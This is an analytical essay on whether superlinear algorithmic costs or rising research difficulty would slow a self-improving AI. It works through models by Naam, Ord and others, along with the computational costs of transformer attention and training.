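# Whether a Self-Improving AI Is Held Back by Its Slowest Superlinear Algorithm

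## The argument and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which AI systems design successively better AI systems, and machine intelligence rises far above the human level in a short time. AI researchers disagree about whether this could happen and how fast. One objection to a fast explosion, based on the theory of algorithms, is that a self-improving AI has to run some algorithm that needs computation that grows faster than the size of the problem, so doubling the AI's computing power falls well short of doubling its intelligence.

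Multiplying two square tables of numbers shows the effect. For tables with N rows and N columns, the schoolbook method takes N^3 multiplications, so tables with 1,000 rows take a billion. If the machine's compute, meaning the number of arithmetic operations it has available, doubles from one billion to two billion, the largest tables it can multiply have about 1,260 rows, because 1,260^3 is roughly two billion. That is 1.26 times as many rows as before, and tables with 2,000 rows would need eight billion operations. If intelligence rises in proportion to the size of problem a system can handle, an AI that doubles its own compute becomes only 26% more intelligent, and it starts its next round of improvement with that smaller gain.

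The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam made a similar argument in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (2014), using a model in which each new AI improves on the last by less. The computer scientist Ed Felten suggested in *Singularity Skepticism 2*, a 2018 post for Princeton CITP, that designing machines may bring diminishing returns, as computer chess does. The philosopher David Thorstad added in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that one bottleneck is enough to slow the process. A bottleneck is a necessary step that holds back the whole process when everything else gets faster.

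### Self-improvement

The argument is against the idea of an intelligence explosion, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines". Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

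*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) supplies the step that makes this repeat. Suppose humans design a machine more intelligent than they are. It is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one better than any that humans could design. Because humans designed the first machine, the new one is better than the first. The same reasoning applies to each successor. This cycle is the self-improvement loop, and the time one turn takes is the generation time, a term from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An AI that builds an entirely new system, rather than rewriting its own files, also counts as self-improving, even if humans still do most of the work.

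Good's reasoning implies a sequence of ever better machines, but not how much better each one is, so the machines could keep improving forever without improving much. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) points out that if each generation's gain is half the previous gain, the system never more than doubles its original intelligence. An explosion requires something like what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The argument from superlinear algorithms is meant to show why the increases in design ability would be less than proportionate.

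### Running time and big-O notation

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a type of problem, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route. Its running time is the number of elementary steps it takes, written as a function of the problem size N, such as the length of the list or the number of cities on the route. Computer scientists count steps because the time in seconds depends on the machine.

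Big-O notation describes how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of its input, N. An algorithm runs in O(N^3) time if, once N is large, the number of steps stays below some fixed multiple of N^3. For example, a procedure that takes 5N^3 + 200N^2 steps is O(N^3). The notation omits the constant 5, and it omits the second term because that term becomes negligible compared with the first as N grows.

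An algorithm's running time is linear if the number of steps grows in proportion to N, and superlinear if it grows faster than that, so that doubling N more than doubles the number of steps. When the time grows as N^k, the power k is the running-time exponent, and any exponent above 1 is superlinear. The term covers a very wide range of growth rates. Gwern notes in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that merge sort, a standard way to put a list in order, takes on the order of N log N steps. Going from a million items to two million multiplies the number of steps by about 2.1, which for almost any practical purpose is no different from doubling it.

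If an algorithm's running time grows as N^k, doubling the compute multiplies the largest solvable N by 2^(1/k), and doubling N multiplies the compute required by 2^k. The table below lists both factors, along with the increase in N from ten doublings of compute.

| Time grows as | Largest solvable N after compute doubles | Largest solvable N after ten doublings (1,024 times the compute) | Cost of doubling N |
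|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 times as large | 1,024 times as large | 2 times |
| N^2 | 1.41 times | 32 times | 4 times |
| N^3 | 1.26 times | 10 times | 8 times |
| N^7 | 1.10 times | 2.7 times | 128 times |
| 2^N | one unit more | ten units more | the square of the original cost |

The bottom row differs in kind from the others. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff) illustrated it with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. The commenter said that, in the worst case, an AI that doubles its hardware can solve the problem for 1,001 cities instead of 1,000.

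Another participant in the same discussion pointed out that doubling the hardware's speed halves the time needed to solve the same problem, whether the running time grows as N or as N^7. The middle columns of the table instead show how much larger a problem can be solved in a fixed time. So it matters a great deal whether a self-improving AI needs to solve larger problems or solve problems of the present size sooner.

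Big-O notation also deliberately ignores constant factors. A linear algorithm that takes 1,000N steps needs more steps than one that takes N^2 whenever N is below 1,000. Gwern stresses that two agents can use algorithms with the same exponent and still differ enormously in what they get done, because one has better code or specialised chips. The running times people quote are usually for the worst case, the slowest input of a given size, which may be rare in practice.

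### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. Self-improvement depends on an algorithm with superlinear running time.
2. The AI cannot avoid that algorithm or replace it with a cheaper one.
3. The whole process goes no faster than its slowest part.
4. Intelligence is proportional to the size of problem the system can handle.
5. Compute does not grow fast enough to compensate.

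From these it is supposed to follow that the gains shrink as the loop turns and the speed-up fades.

Premise 1 is that a particular kind of algorithm sits inside the loop, but its defenders tend to support it with general remarks about the world. Naam writes that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly", and a commenter under *Why AI may not foom* called problems with linear algorithms a "small, lucky subset" of the interesting ones. Both remarks could be true without establishing the premise, because a problem can be hard and common without being one that an AI has to solve to build a better AI. Supporting the premise requires naming the algorithm and showing where in the loop it runs.

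The second premise moves from a claim about an algorithm to a claim about a problem. The N^3 in the opening example applies to the schoolbook method, and other methods multiply the same tables in fewer steps. A claim that a problem itself takes many steps covers every possible method of solving it, so it is much harder to establish. One can also settle for a good answer instead of the perfect one. Walsh, who lists computational complexity among six arguments against runaway growth, grants that much of the theory concerns the worst case and that AI often relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. The fallback position is that heuristics have limits too, and that some classes of problem will defeat even a superhuman intelligence. That seems right, but premise 2 requires that AI research be among those classes.

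Premise 3 extends the limit from one component to the whole system. How soon that limit matters depends on the share of running time the slow component takes initially. If a machine spends a thousandth of its time on a cubic routine and the rest on linear ones, the cubic routine would take as much time as everything else only when the problems had grown about 32 times larger.

No theorem about algorithms links N to intelligence, so premise 4 needs separate support. One reasonable motive for it is that thinking faster doesn't seem to be the same as thinking better. Chalmers assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an increase in intelligence, and Walsh adapts a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. But speed alone may be enough to accelerate the loop. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed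 explosion, and quotes a 1996 version of the latter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. In that version, computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the whole series is over within four years.

The running-time exponent affects that scenario only if each new chip is a bigger design problem than the last. Suppose each chip has twice as many transistors as its predecessor, and laying out N transistors takes N^3 steps. Each design then takes eight times as many steps as the one before, so designers running at double speed need four times as long to finish it. The intervals between chips get longer instead of shorter. The argument therefore needs either premise 4 or some reason to think that the research problems themselves keep getting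 bigger.

Premise 5 matters more than it appears to, because the first four premises make growth slower but don't make it fade. If compute doubles every year, the largest problem a cubic algorithm can solve grows by 26% a year, doubling every three years. That is still exponential growth. With a 2^N algorithm, the largest solvable problem grows by one unit a year, which is linear. Walsh writes that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity", with super-exponential algorithms as the example. The remark is correct for algorithms of that sort, but not for N^2 or N^3. If the algorithm is polynomial, growth fades only if compute grows too slowly, and "compute" here has to include the effect of better software, which lets the same chips do more useful work. Gwern objects on this ground that Naam's reasoning treats the AI's resources as fixed, when a capable agent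 would get more.

The conclusion is also limited to the speed of self-improvement. The five premises above could all be true even if AI passes human ability at a steady pace and changes a great deal. Walsh expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years while arguing that no runaway would follow. Gwern reconstructs a broader complexity argument in eight steps, which ends with the claim that AI will have only small long-term consequences. That claim requires further premises, for example that solving a slightly larger problem earns only a slightly larger reward, and that slightly larger rewards never add up to much.

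### Three things "superlinear" may describe

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from using "superlinear" in several senses. So far it has referred to how an algorithm's running time grows with its input, as measured by the exponent k.

"Superlinear" can also describe how the compute needed to train a model grows with the model's size. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, on a large body of data. If a developer doubles both the parameters and the data, training takes about four times as much compute, because twice as many parameters are adjusted on twice as many examples. This would be true even if every routine involved ran in linear time. How much the extra compute improves the model is a separate question. In a footnote about scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute,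 Thorstad argues that the relationships they describe fall short of the proportionality Chalmers needs.

People also use the word more loosely for the effort needed to find the next improvement. If reaching capability I takes research effort that grows as I^p, p is the difficulty exponent. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back, so that the easy ones are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator, and in the 2000s it yielded less than one. The yield fell because the remaining drugs were harder to find, and the decline doesn't measure the running time of any software.

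Either exponent can be high while the other is low. An AI might consist entirely of linear-time routines (low k) yet face a field of research where each new idea takes ten times as much work as the last. Or it might depend on a cubic routine that a clever researcher could replace in an afternoon.

Naam's argument switches from one exponent to the other. It begins with computational chemistry, where the fastest approximate methods take time that grows as N^2, with N the size of the simulated system. It then supposes "by analogy" that designing intelligence is an N^2 problem, but N is now the intelligence of the AI being designed. A follow-up post, which Gwern quotes, states the second idea directly, saying that building a mind twice as intelligent as another will probably take more than twice the effort. That may well be true, but it is a claim about p, while the time needed to simulate molecules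 is evidence about k. Felten does something similar in a post for Princeton CITP when he calls the returns to machine design "a question in computational complexity theory". The textbook version of that theory deals with how the resources needed to solve well-defined problems grow with problem size, and nobody has formulated "design a better AI" as such a problem.

The word "superlinear" also appears in the recent literature with the opposite implication. Superlinear growth in the computation an algorithm needs works against an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses "super-linear" to describe how an AI's rate of progress depends on the capability it has already reached. If doubling its capability more than doubles its rate of progress, and this effect keeps getting stronger without limit, capability grows faster than exponentially, which produces an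 explosion.

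## What a superlinear difficulty does to a self-improvement loop

Naam's comparison with computational chemistry is not evidence about the difficulty exponent p, but p may still be high. The self-improvement loop could stop, slow down or keep accelerating, depending partly on p and partly on assumptions that writers in this debate often leave unstated, such as whether each AI builds on its predecessors' research.

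### Naam's numbers

Naam has published two versions of the key calculation. In the original 2014 post, which Gwern quotes, Naam treats designing intelligence as an N^2 problem and says that an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it can design a new one "only 70% as intelligent as itself". He appears to get this figure by assuming that a designer can produce an intelligence equal to the square root of its own. An AI of intelligence 2 would then produce a successor of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is 70.7% of its own.

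That rule contradicts the starting assumption, though. Under it, a team of intelligence 1 would produce an AI of intelligence 1, but the team in the example produced one of intelligence 2. The rule needs a factor of 2, so that each designer builds a successor whose intelligence is twice the square root of its own. The AI of intelligence 2 then builds one of intelligence 2.83, which is 41% better than itself instead of 29% worse. In the corrected version of the post on Naam's own site, the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the next gain is 19%, and the gains keep shrinking, so the total improvement approaches one doubling. The sequence 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and so on towards 4 matches these figures.

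A follow-up post by Naam contains a chart by Paul Baumbart, a reader of the blog, that extends the calculation to other levels of difficulty. Intelligence on the chart means "ability to do A.I. R&D", and an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. An AI of intelligence 3 therefore does three times as much research in one project as the original team did. If the research needed to build a mind of intelligence I grows as I^p, these assumptions give the following rule:

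new intelligence = 2 × (designer's intelligence)^(1/p)

With p = 1, intelligence doubles each generation (2, 4, 8, 16). With p = 2 it approaches 4, and with p = 3 it goes 2, 2.52, 2.72 and approaches 2.83. For any p above 1, growth levels off at 2^(p/(p−1)), where an AI can only build another as intelligent as itself. Naam concludes that "almost any non-linear difficulty in boosting intelligence means that no runaway occurs". That is correct within the model, but the ceiling depends heavily on p, rising from 8 at p = 1.5 to 2,048 at p = 1.1. Most people would call it a runaway if an AI reached 2,048 times the research ability of the original team.

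Naam also considers exponential difficulty, where effort grows as e^I, and describes it as the lowest line on the chart. Under the same rule, that case approaches a ceiling of about 3.15, which is below the ceiling for p = 2 but above the one for p = 3. e^I grows proportionally faster than I^3 only once I passes 3, so cubic difficulty limits the loop more at this scale. The exponential curve can be the lowest only if the chart has no cubic curve, or if Baumbart's rule differs slightly from this one.

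### What the chart leaves out

Gwern's objection to the 70% version is that an AI can copy itself. A copy is as intelligent as the original and takes almost no effort to make, so no AI would have to accept a successor weaker than itself. This rules out the falling sequence but not the corrected one, in which each successor is better than its designer until growth reaches the ceiling. In that sequence, a thousand copies of an AI at the ceiling would have a thousand times its research capacity, provided there are chips to run them on and they don't duplicate each other's work. With p = 2, a thousand times the effort is enough to build a successor about 32 times as intelligent.

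The chart excludes this possibility because every generation gets the same fixed allotment of time and compute. Naam notes that the curves omit new hardware arriving over time, although they are meant to include any hardware the AI designs for itself. Gwern reads the model as one in which each generation uses, say, one processor-year and gets a smaller percentage gain than the last. Equivalently, each doubling of intelligence takes more computation than the previous one, four times as much if p = 2. That increase doesn't itself imply a ceiling, which appears in the chart because the allotment never grows.

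Gwern also rejects Naam's test for a takeoff, which is whether the AI reaches "escape velocity". Good and Vinge required only that intelligence end up far above the human level, which can happen even if it doesn't increase forever. Even a ceiling of 4 is higher than it looks, because the unit is the whole team that built the first AI. Naam estimates that tens or hundreds of thousands of people are behind such a system, counting those who develop its hardware.

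Naam uses that number to argue that the first smarter-than-human AI will be no match for its makers as a group. That's reasonable, but it makes little difference in Baumbart's model. Take an AI with only 1% of the team's research ability. With p = 2, its first three successors have 20%, 89% and 189% of the team's ability, so the weak start sets the loop back about three generations. It catches up so quickly because a mind a tenth as intelligent takes only a hundredth of the effort to build. It is hard to believe that in real research an AI that contributes almost nothing to the team's work could build one 20 times better in a single project.

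The novelist William Hertling, replying to Naam in 2014, agreed that there would be no sudden takeoff and gave the time needed to test improvements as a further reason. In Hertling's example, the first AI needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas to try. Each idea takes ten hours of training, an hour of assessment and an hour of checks that nothing else has got worse. Testing the ideas one at a time would take 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years, for one round of improvements, and an AI this large cannot run many tests at once.

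Hertling nevertheless expected what he called a soft takeoff. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that first needs 10,000 computers will need about 100 after ten years and one after twenty. A cluster of the original size could then run 10,000 copies, or one AI up to 10,000 times faster. Hertling compares this with chess, which has hundreds or low thousands of very strong human players, while millions of computers can run the best program. None of this requires an AI to design a more intelligent one. The growth in computing power also removes most of the testing delay for an AI of the original size, because 1,000 computers could finish all the tests in 12 hours. A newer AI that again filled the whole cluster would bring the delay back.

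### When research accumulates

In Baumbart's model, every AI also starts its design work from nothing, as if it had to repeat all the research that produced it before making any progress. An AI at the ceiling spends its entire project rebuilding an AI like itself. This is odd, because real researchers start from what others have found.

To include this, let R be all the research effort so far, and suppose that reaching intelligence I takes a total of R = I^p. Suppose also, as on the chart, that an AI of intelligence I does research at speed I. The growth rate then follows in two steps:

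1. Because R = I^p, raising I at a rate of dI/dt takes research at a rate of p × I^(p−1) × dI/dt.
2. The AI supplies research at rate I. Setting the two rates equal gives dI/dt = I^(2−p)/p.

If I starts at 1, one unit of time is how long the first AI would take to repeat all the research that led to it, working at its initial speed. The table compares the two models.

| p | Ceiling if each AI starts from nothing | I at time t if research accumulates | I after 10 units of time | I after 100 units |
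|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 1/(1 − t)^2 | infinite at t = 1 | – |
| 1 | none | e^t | 22,000 | 3 × 10^43 |
| 1.5 | 8 | (1 + t/3)^2 | 19 | 1,180 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 + t/2 | 6 | 51 |
| 3 | 2.83 | √(1 + 2t/3) | 2.8 | 8.2 |

Growth is faster than exponential for any p below 1 and exponential at p = 1. It is linear at p = 2 and roughly follows the square root of time at p = 3. For every p above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps falling, but growth continues without a ceiling. At p = 2, the first three doublings take 2, 4 and 8 units of time. At p = 3, each doubling takes four times as long as the one before.

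*Why AI may not foom* describes the same threshold by sorting possible improvements into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the AI's software. If each tier is twice as hard as the one before, the doubling time stays constant, because the AI doing the work has also become twice as capable. Growth slows if the difficulty more than doubles from tier to tier, and accelerates if it less than doubles. In terms of p, each tier is 2^p times as hard as the one before, so the threshold is p = 1.

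The exponent sets the shape of the growth but not its speed. The post describes an AI that matches the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research, and carries on at their pace. Even with p = 1, its software improves by little more than 1% in the first year and takes over half a century to double. This assumes that research effort was the same in each of the 80 years. If effort had instead grown by 25% a year, all the past work would equal only about four and a half years at the final pace, and the software would double in about three years.

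All of these curves assume constant compute. If compute instead grows at a steady percentage rate g, and the number of AIs doing research grows with it, the slowing curves in the table become exponential. For any p above 1, the long-run growth rate of I is then g/(p−1). If human researchers increased their total effort at the same rate, I would grow at only g/p in the long run, because the researchers wouldn't get better as they do in the loop. With compute doubling every year and p = 3, I would double every three years with human researchers and every two years in the loop. With p = 2, those doubling times would be two years and one year.

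Intel, Naam's favourite example, fits this version better than it fits Baumbart's chart. Naam describes the company as an existing superhuman intelligence that improves itself, in which tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. No takeoff followed, and the doubling time stayed roughly constant. That is still exponential growth, whereas a loop like the one on the chart would have levelled off within a few generations. Intel's inputs were growing too. *Why AI may not foom* notes that research budgets in the semiconductor industry rose greatly over the same period, so the steady doubling is compatible with a p well above 1.

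### The link to returns to research

Recent models of AI progress usually express the same relationship through the returns to research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software efficiency is how much capability a fixed amount of compute yields. If I is software efficiency, R = I^p means that doubling R multiplies I by 2^(1/p), which is 1/p doublings. So r = 1/p, and r is above 1 exactly when p is below 1. With p = 2, r is 0.5, and doubling all the research ever done in the field raises efficiency by only 41%.

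The equation r = 1/p holds only if doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. In practice, researchers duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. Economists account for this with another exponent, λ (lambda), and count the work of L researchers as L^λ. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by 62%, and the loop accelerates only if p is below 0.7.

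Some writers have looked to human evolution for evidence that p is low. *Why AI may not foom* quotes Yudkowsky's point that the human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet humans can build things a thousand times as impressive as anything chimpanzees make. This suggests that natural selection met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. The post replies that hunter-gatherers, who lack modern education, don't build such things either. It adds that evolution could improve many features of the brain at once, such as the density of neurons and the connections between them, and their effects may multiply, whereas an AI confined to its existing hardware can improve only its software. These replies seem fair, and brain evolution probably tells us little about how hard it is to find a better training method.

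### Generation time

The equation for dI/dt models improvement as continuous, with every hour of research making the AI slightly better straight away. In practice someone has to train, modify and test a system before it can contribute to the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord works out the consequences in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research organisation Forethought published in August 2026.

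Ord starts from the equation dA/dt = c × A^s, where A is some measure of AI capability and c is a constant. (Ord writes the exponent as r, but it is a different quantity from the returns to research.) One derivation of this equation begins with a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which progress depends on the number of researchers and gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Recent work replaces the researchers with AIs and sets AI labour equal to compute times software efficiency. With compute constant, s equals 1 + λ − p. Without duplication, λ is 1, so s is 2 − p, the same exponent as in the equation for dI/dt.

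When s is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, as in the table's row for p = 0.5. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. The usual view is that the equation may describe the process well until it reaches some limit. Ord also notes that a model in which A is efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. That makes it something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

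The asymptote disappears if the generation time is fixed. If each generation takes a year to build, however capable its designer is, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is finite no matter how large the gains are. With p = 0.5, the rule from Baumbart's chart makes each AI's intelligence twice the square of its designer's, which gives 2, 8, 128, 32,768 and then about two billion in the fifth year. This growth is far faster than exponential.

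Growth has an asymptote only if the generations shorten quickly enough for infinitely many of them to fit into a finite time, as they do in Yudkowsky's speed explosion, where the whole series takes four years. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting this condition. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100 years. Ord proves that growth has an asymptote exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and capability eventually passes every level. Larger gains can't compensate for generations that shorten too slowly. Multiplying A by 2^A in every generation produces no asymptote if the generation times are 1/n, whereas adding only 1/n to A each time produces one if they are 1/n^1.01.

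Generation time and doubling time are different. A loop that doubles capability in a one-second generation has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in a two-second generation. In the example with yearly generations and p = 0.5, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one year, so a shrinking doubling time does not imply an asymptote.

Generation times probably can't fall to zero. Among the feedback loops Ord lists, redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, developing a better way to train one takes months, and replacing the lithography process used to make advanced chips takes decades. Ord expects that AI could shorten any of these by a substantial factor before reaching a minimum. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of gains early if nothing else improved.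 Hertling's tests can set a minimum, because on given hardware a ten-hour training run takes ten hours however intelligent the AI that proposed it is.

Growth can still be very fast when there is a floor on generation time. Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes a year, and each takes 10% less time than the last. (A p of about 0.85 gives this pattern in the continuous equation.) Without a floor, infinitely many generations fit into ten years, and the curve becomes vertical at year ten. If no generation can take less than a month, the loop reaches that floor after 24 generations, a little over nine years in, and has completed 33 generations by year ten. Growth at the floor is exponential and has no vertical asymptote, but capability still doubles every month, which is about a 4,000-fold increase per year.

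Ord finds it plausible that growth starts as an exponential at the pace of human research, accelerates as AI takes over more of the loop, settles into a much steeper exponential at the floor, and flattens as capability approaches some limit. Growth at the floor is exponential only if each generation improves capability by a fixed proportion. It is linear if each generation adds a fixed amount, and faster than exponential if the proportion keeps rising. Ord adds that even if the loop only made progress ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of human-only progress.

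These possibilities would be hard to distinguish using early data. Monthly growth that goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by ten percentage points each month never produces an asymptote, though it might look like the approach to one. Near a threshold such as r = 1, small measurement errors completely change the long-run forecast, and the available measures of AI progress are rough and depend on the scale used for capability.

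### How p relates to running time

None of these growth results depends on the running time of a particular algorithm, and research can be slow for other reasons. *Why AI may not foom* cites an estimate that research on compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions, made typical programs dominated by whole-number arithmetic run 3.3 times faster between about 1970 and 2001, or one doubling every 18 years. It suggests that progress was slow because a compiler has to handle a huge variety of programs, an explanation that doesn't involve the compiler's own running time.

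How much an algorithm's running-time exponent adds to p depends on other facts about the research. Suppose that reaching intelligence I requires testing a number of ideas that grows as I^a, and that each test runs an algorithm with running-time exponent k on a problem whose size grows as I^b. The total effort then grows as I^(a + bk), so p = a + bk. If the test problems don't get larger as the AI improves, b is 0 and even a cubic algorithm adds nothing to p. If they grow in proportion to I and the number of ideas grows as I^2, p is 3 even with a linear algorithm. When Naam goes from N^2 chemistry to N^2 intelligence design, he in effect assumes that a is 0, b is 1 and k is 2.

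## Which parts of today's AI systems have superlinear costs

The obvious place to look for premise 1's superlinear algorithm is inside the AI itself. Nearly all the leading systems are large language models built on the transformer, a neural-network design from 2017. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The amounts of computation needed to read text, write text and train the model grow at different rates.

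### Matrix multiplication

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in each layer is multiplying these vectors by matrices, which are tables of parameters. Multiplying two N-by-N matrices by the schoolbook method takes about N^3 steps, but this does not make a language model's running time cubic in the length of its input.

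The number of operations needed to multiply a model's weight matrix by its token vectors grows linearly with the number of parameters and with the number of tokens, even though the formula for multiplying two N × N matrices is cubic in N. For example, a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has 67 million parameters. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter, or 134 million in all. To process 8,192 tokens together, the model stacks their vectors into a second square matrix and performs 8,192 times as many operations, about 1.1 trillion, or 2 × 8,192^3. Doubling N in the cubic formula multiplies the number of operations by eight because it doubles the number of tokens and quadruples the number of parameters.

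*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, says that cubic growth is a large part of the reason for building models around matrix multiplication. As the matrices get larger, the arithmetic grows as N^3, but the data moved in and out of memory grows only as N^2. Large multiplications therefore keep a chip busy calculating, and few other operations have this property.

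Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 49 billion. The arithmetic per token is linear in the number of parameters the token uses, so a developer can add more experts while hardly changing it.

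### Attention

Attention is the part of the transformer that moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a relevance score for every earlier token, then combines their information in proportion to the scores. The number of token pairs grows as the square of the text length, so doubling the text quadruples this work.

How much this matters depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers each token's vector contains. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of attention operations to parameter operations as T/(8d), where T is the text length in tokens and d is the width. A model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 has about 69 billion parameters in those layers, so each token takes 137 billion operations before attention. For each token processed, attention adds about 2.1 million operations per token in the text.

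| Text length in tokens | Parameter operations per token | Attention operations per token | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 137 billion | 2 billion | 1.5% |
| 8,000 | 137 billion | 17 billion | 11% |
| 65,536 | 137 billion | 137 billion | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 137 billion | 2,100 billion | 94% |

A text 1,000 times as long takes about 16,000 times as much computation to read, equivalent to an exponent of 1.4 over this range. The formula slightly overestimates the computation because it also counts each token's pairing with later tokens. A program that skips those pairs halves the attention computation and raises the break-even point to about 131,000 tokens. The break-even point is higher still in wider models, because the parameter computation grows with the square of the width, while attention grows only in proportion to width.

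In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI measured how long commercial models take to produce their first token after receiving prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted time had a clear quadratic term, which accounted for about 6% of the delay at 100,000 tokens and 42% at 850,000. The later GPT-6 Astra also had a quadratic term. The time grew linearly for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and the noisier results for Claude Opus 5 were consistent with linear growth. Epoch AI infers that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models. OpenAI also limits the computation in its coding tool Codex, which by default condenses a session's history before it reaches 272,000 tokens.

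Attention is the strongest example for premise 1, because text length is plausibly related to intelligence. Current models solve hard problems by writing long chains of reasoning, and attention processes all of that text. DeepSeek-AI describes attention's quadratic complexity as a fundamental constraint on gains from longer reasoning.

### Cheaper kinds of attention

Developers have responded by replacing much of the full attention in their models. DeepSeek introduced one widely copied method in September 2025. As *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains, a small "indexer" first gives every earlier token a rough score using short vectors. The model then runs full attention on only the highest-scoring tokens, for example 2,048 out of 128,000. This makes the compute for the main attention grow linearly with the text length. The indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so total compute still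 grows quadratically, but each comparison takes much less compute.

Linear attention lowers the exponent from 2 to 1. Kimi Delta Attention, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, replaces the growing list of past tokens with a table of fixed size, so the work per token is the same at any text length. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on another model that uses this method, explains that the model looks up what the table already holds for the new token's key, compares that with the new value and writes in the difference, while older information fades. Most developers who use such layers keep full attention in some layers, often one in four. The exponent then stays at 2, but with one layer in four the quadratic term falls to a quarter.

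DeepSeek-AI estimates that, at a length of one million tokens, its V4-Pro model needs 27% as many operations per token as its predecessor V3.2, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters on each token and V3.2 already had the indexer.

Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* that sparse attention works only if it keeps the tokens that turn out to matter, and that a model with a fixed-size table can no longer look up an individual past token. They examined eleven of the strongest models with downloadable parameters, and all of them retained some way of retrieving individual tokens. Mixed designs made up 17 of the 27 model releases in their 2026 inventory, compared with none of six in 2022–2023.

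Ding (2026), in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, proves that sparse attention can in principle severely reduce accuracy. In the task studied, a model must work out an address from information scattered across the whole text, then report the bit stored there. Two layers of full attention can do this perfectly. A sparse model with three layers does barely better than a coin toss if the number of tokens it selects is below roughly the square root of the text length. With four layers, the threshold is roughly the cube root.

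That threshold falls quickly as layers are added, and real models have dozens. Ding also proves that a sparse model with enough layers can do the task perfectly. By that formula, three layers are enough for a million-token text if each token selects 2,048 others. Training might not produce such a solution, but the theorem doesn't show that current models fail. Ding suggests that sparse attention may help explain why open models have fallen further behind closed ones since mid-2026. The timing is consistent with this, but also with other explanations that Ding acknowledges, such as differences in compute. If Epoch AI's inference about Claude is right, at least one leading closed developer has also moved away from full attention.

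### Training compute

Training costs about six operations per parameter per token. Two of these are the ordinary pass through the model, and the other four calculate how to change the parameters so that the prediction improves. The total is therefore:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out attention, which is reasonable when the training texts are short.

The usual reason for increasing parameters and text together comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2022). The DeepMind team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best use of a fixed compute budget. They concluded that developers should double the training text whenever they double the model's size. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, with the same compute as their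 earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion, but on four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Its ratio of text to parameters is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because prediction error falls at about the same rate with more parameters as with more text, so neither should get a growing share of the budget.

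Training Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes 5.9 × 10^23 operations. With twice the compute, the rule of scaling parameters and tokens equally gives 99 billion parameters and about 2 trillion tokens. The model becomes 1.41 times as large, the same factor by which doubling compute increases the input size an N^2 algorithm can handle.

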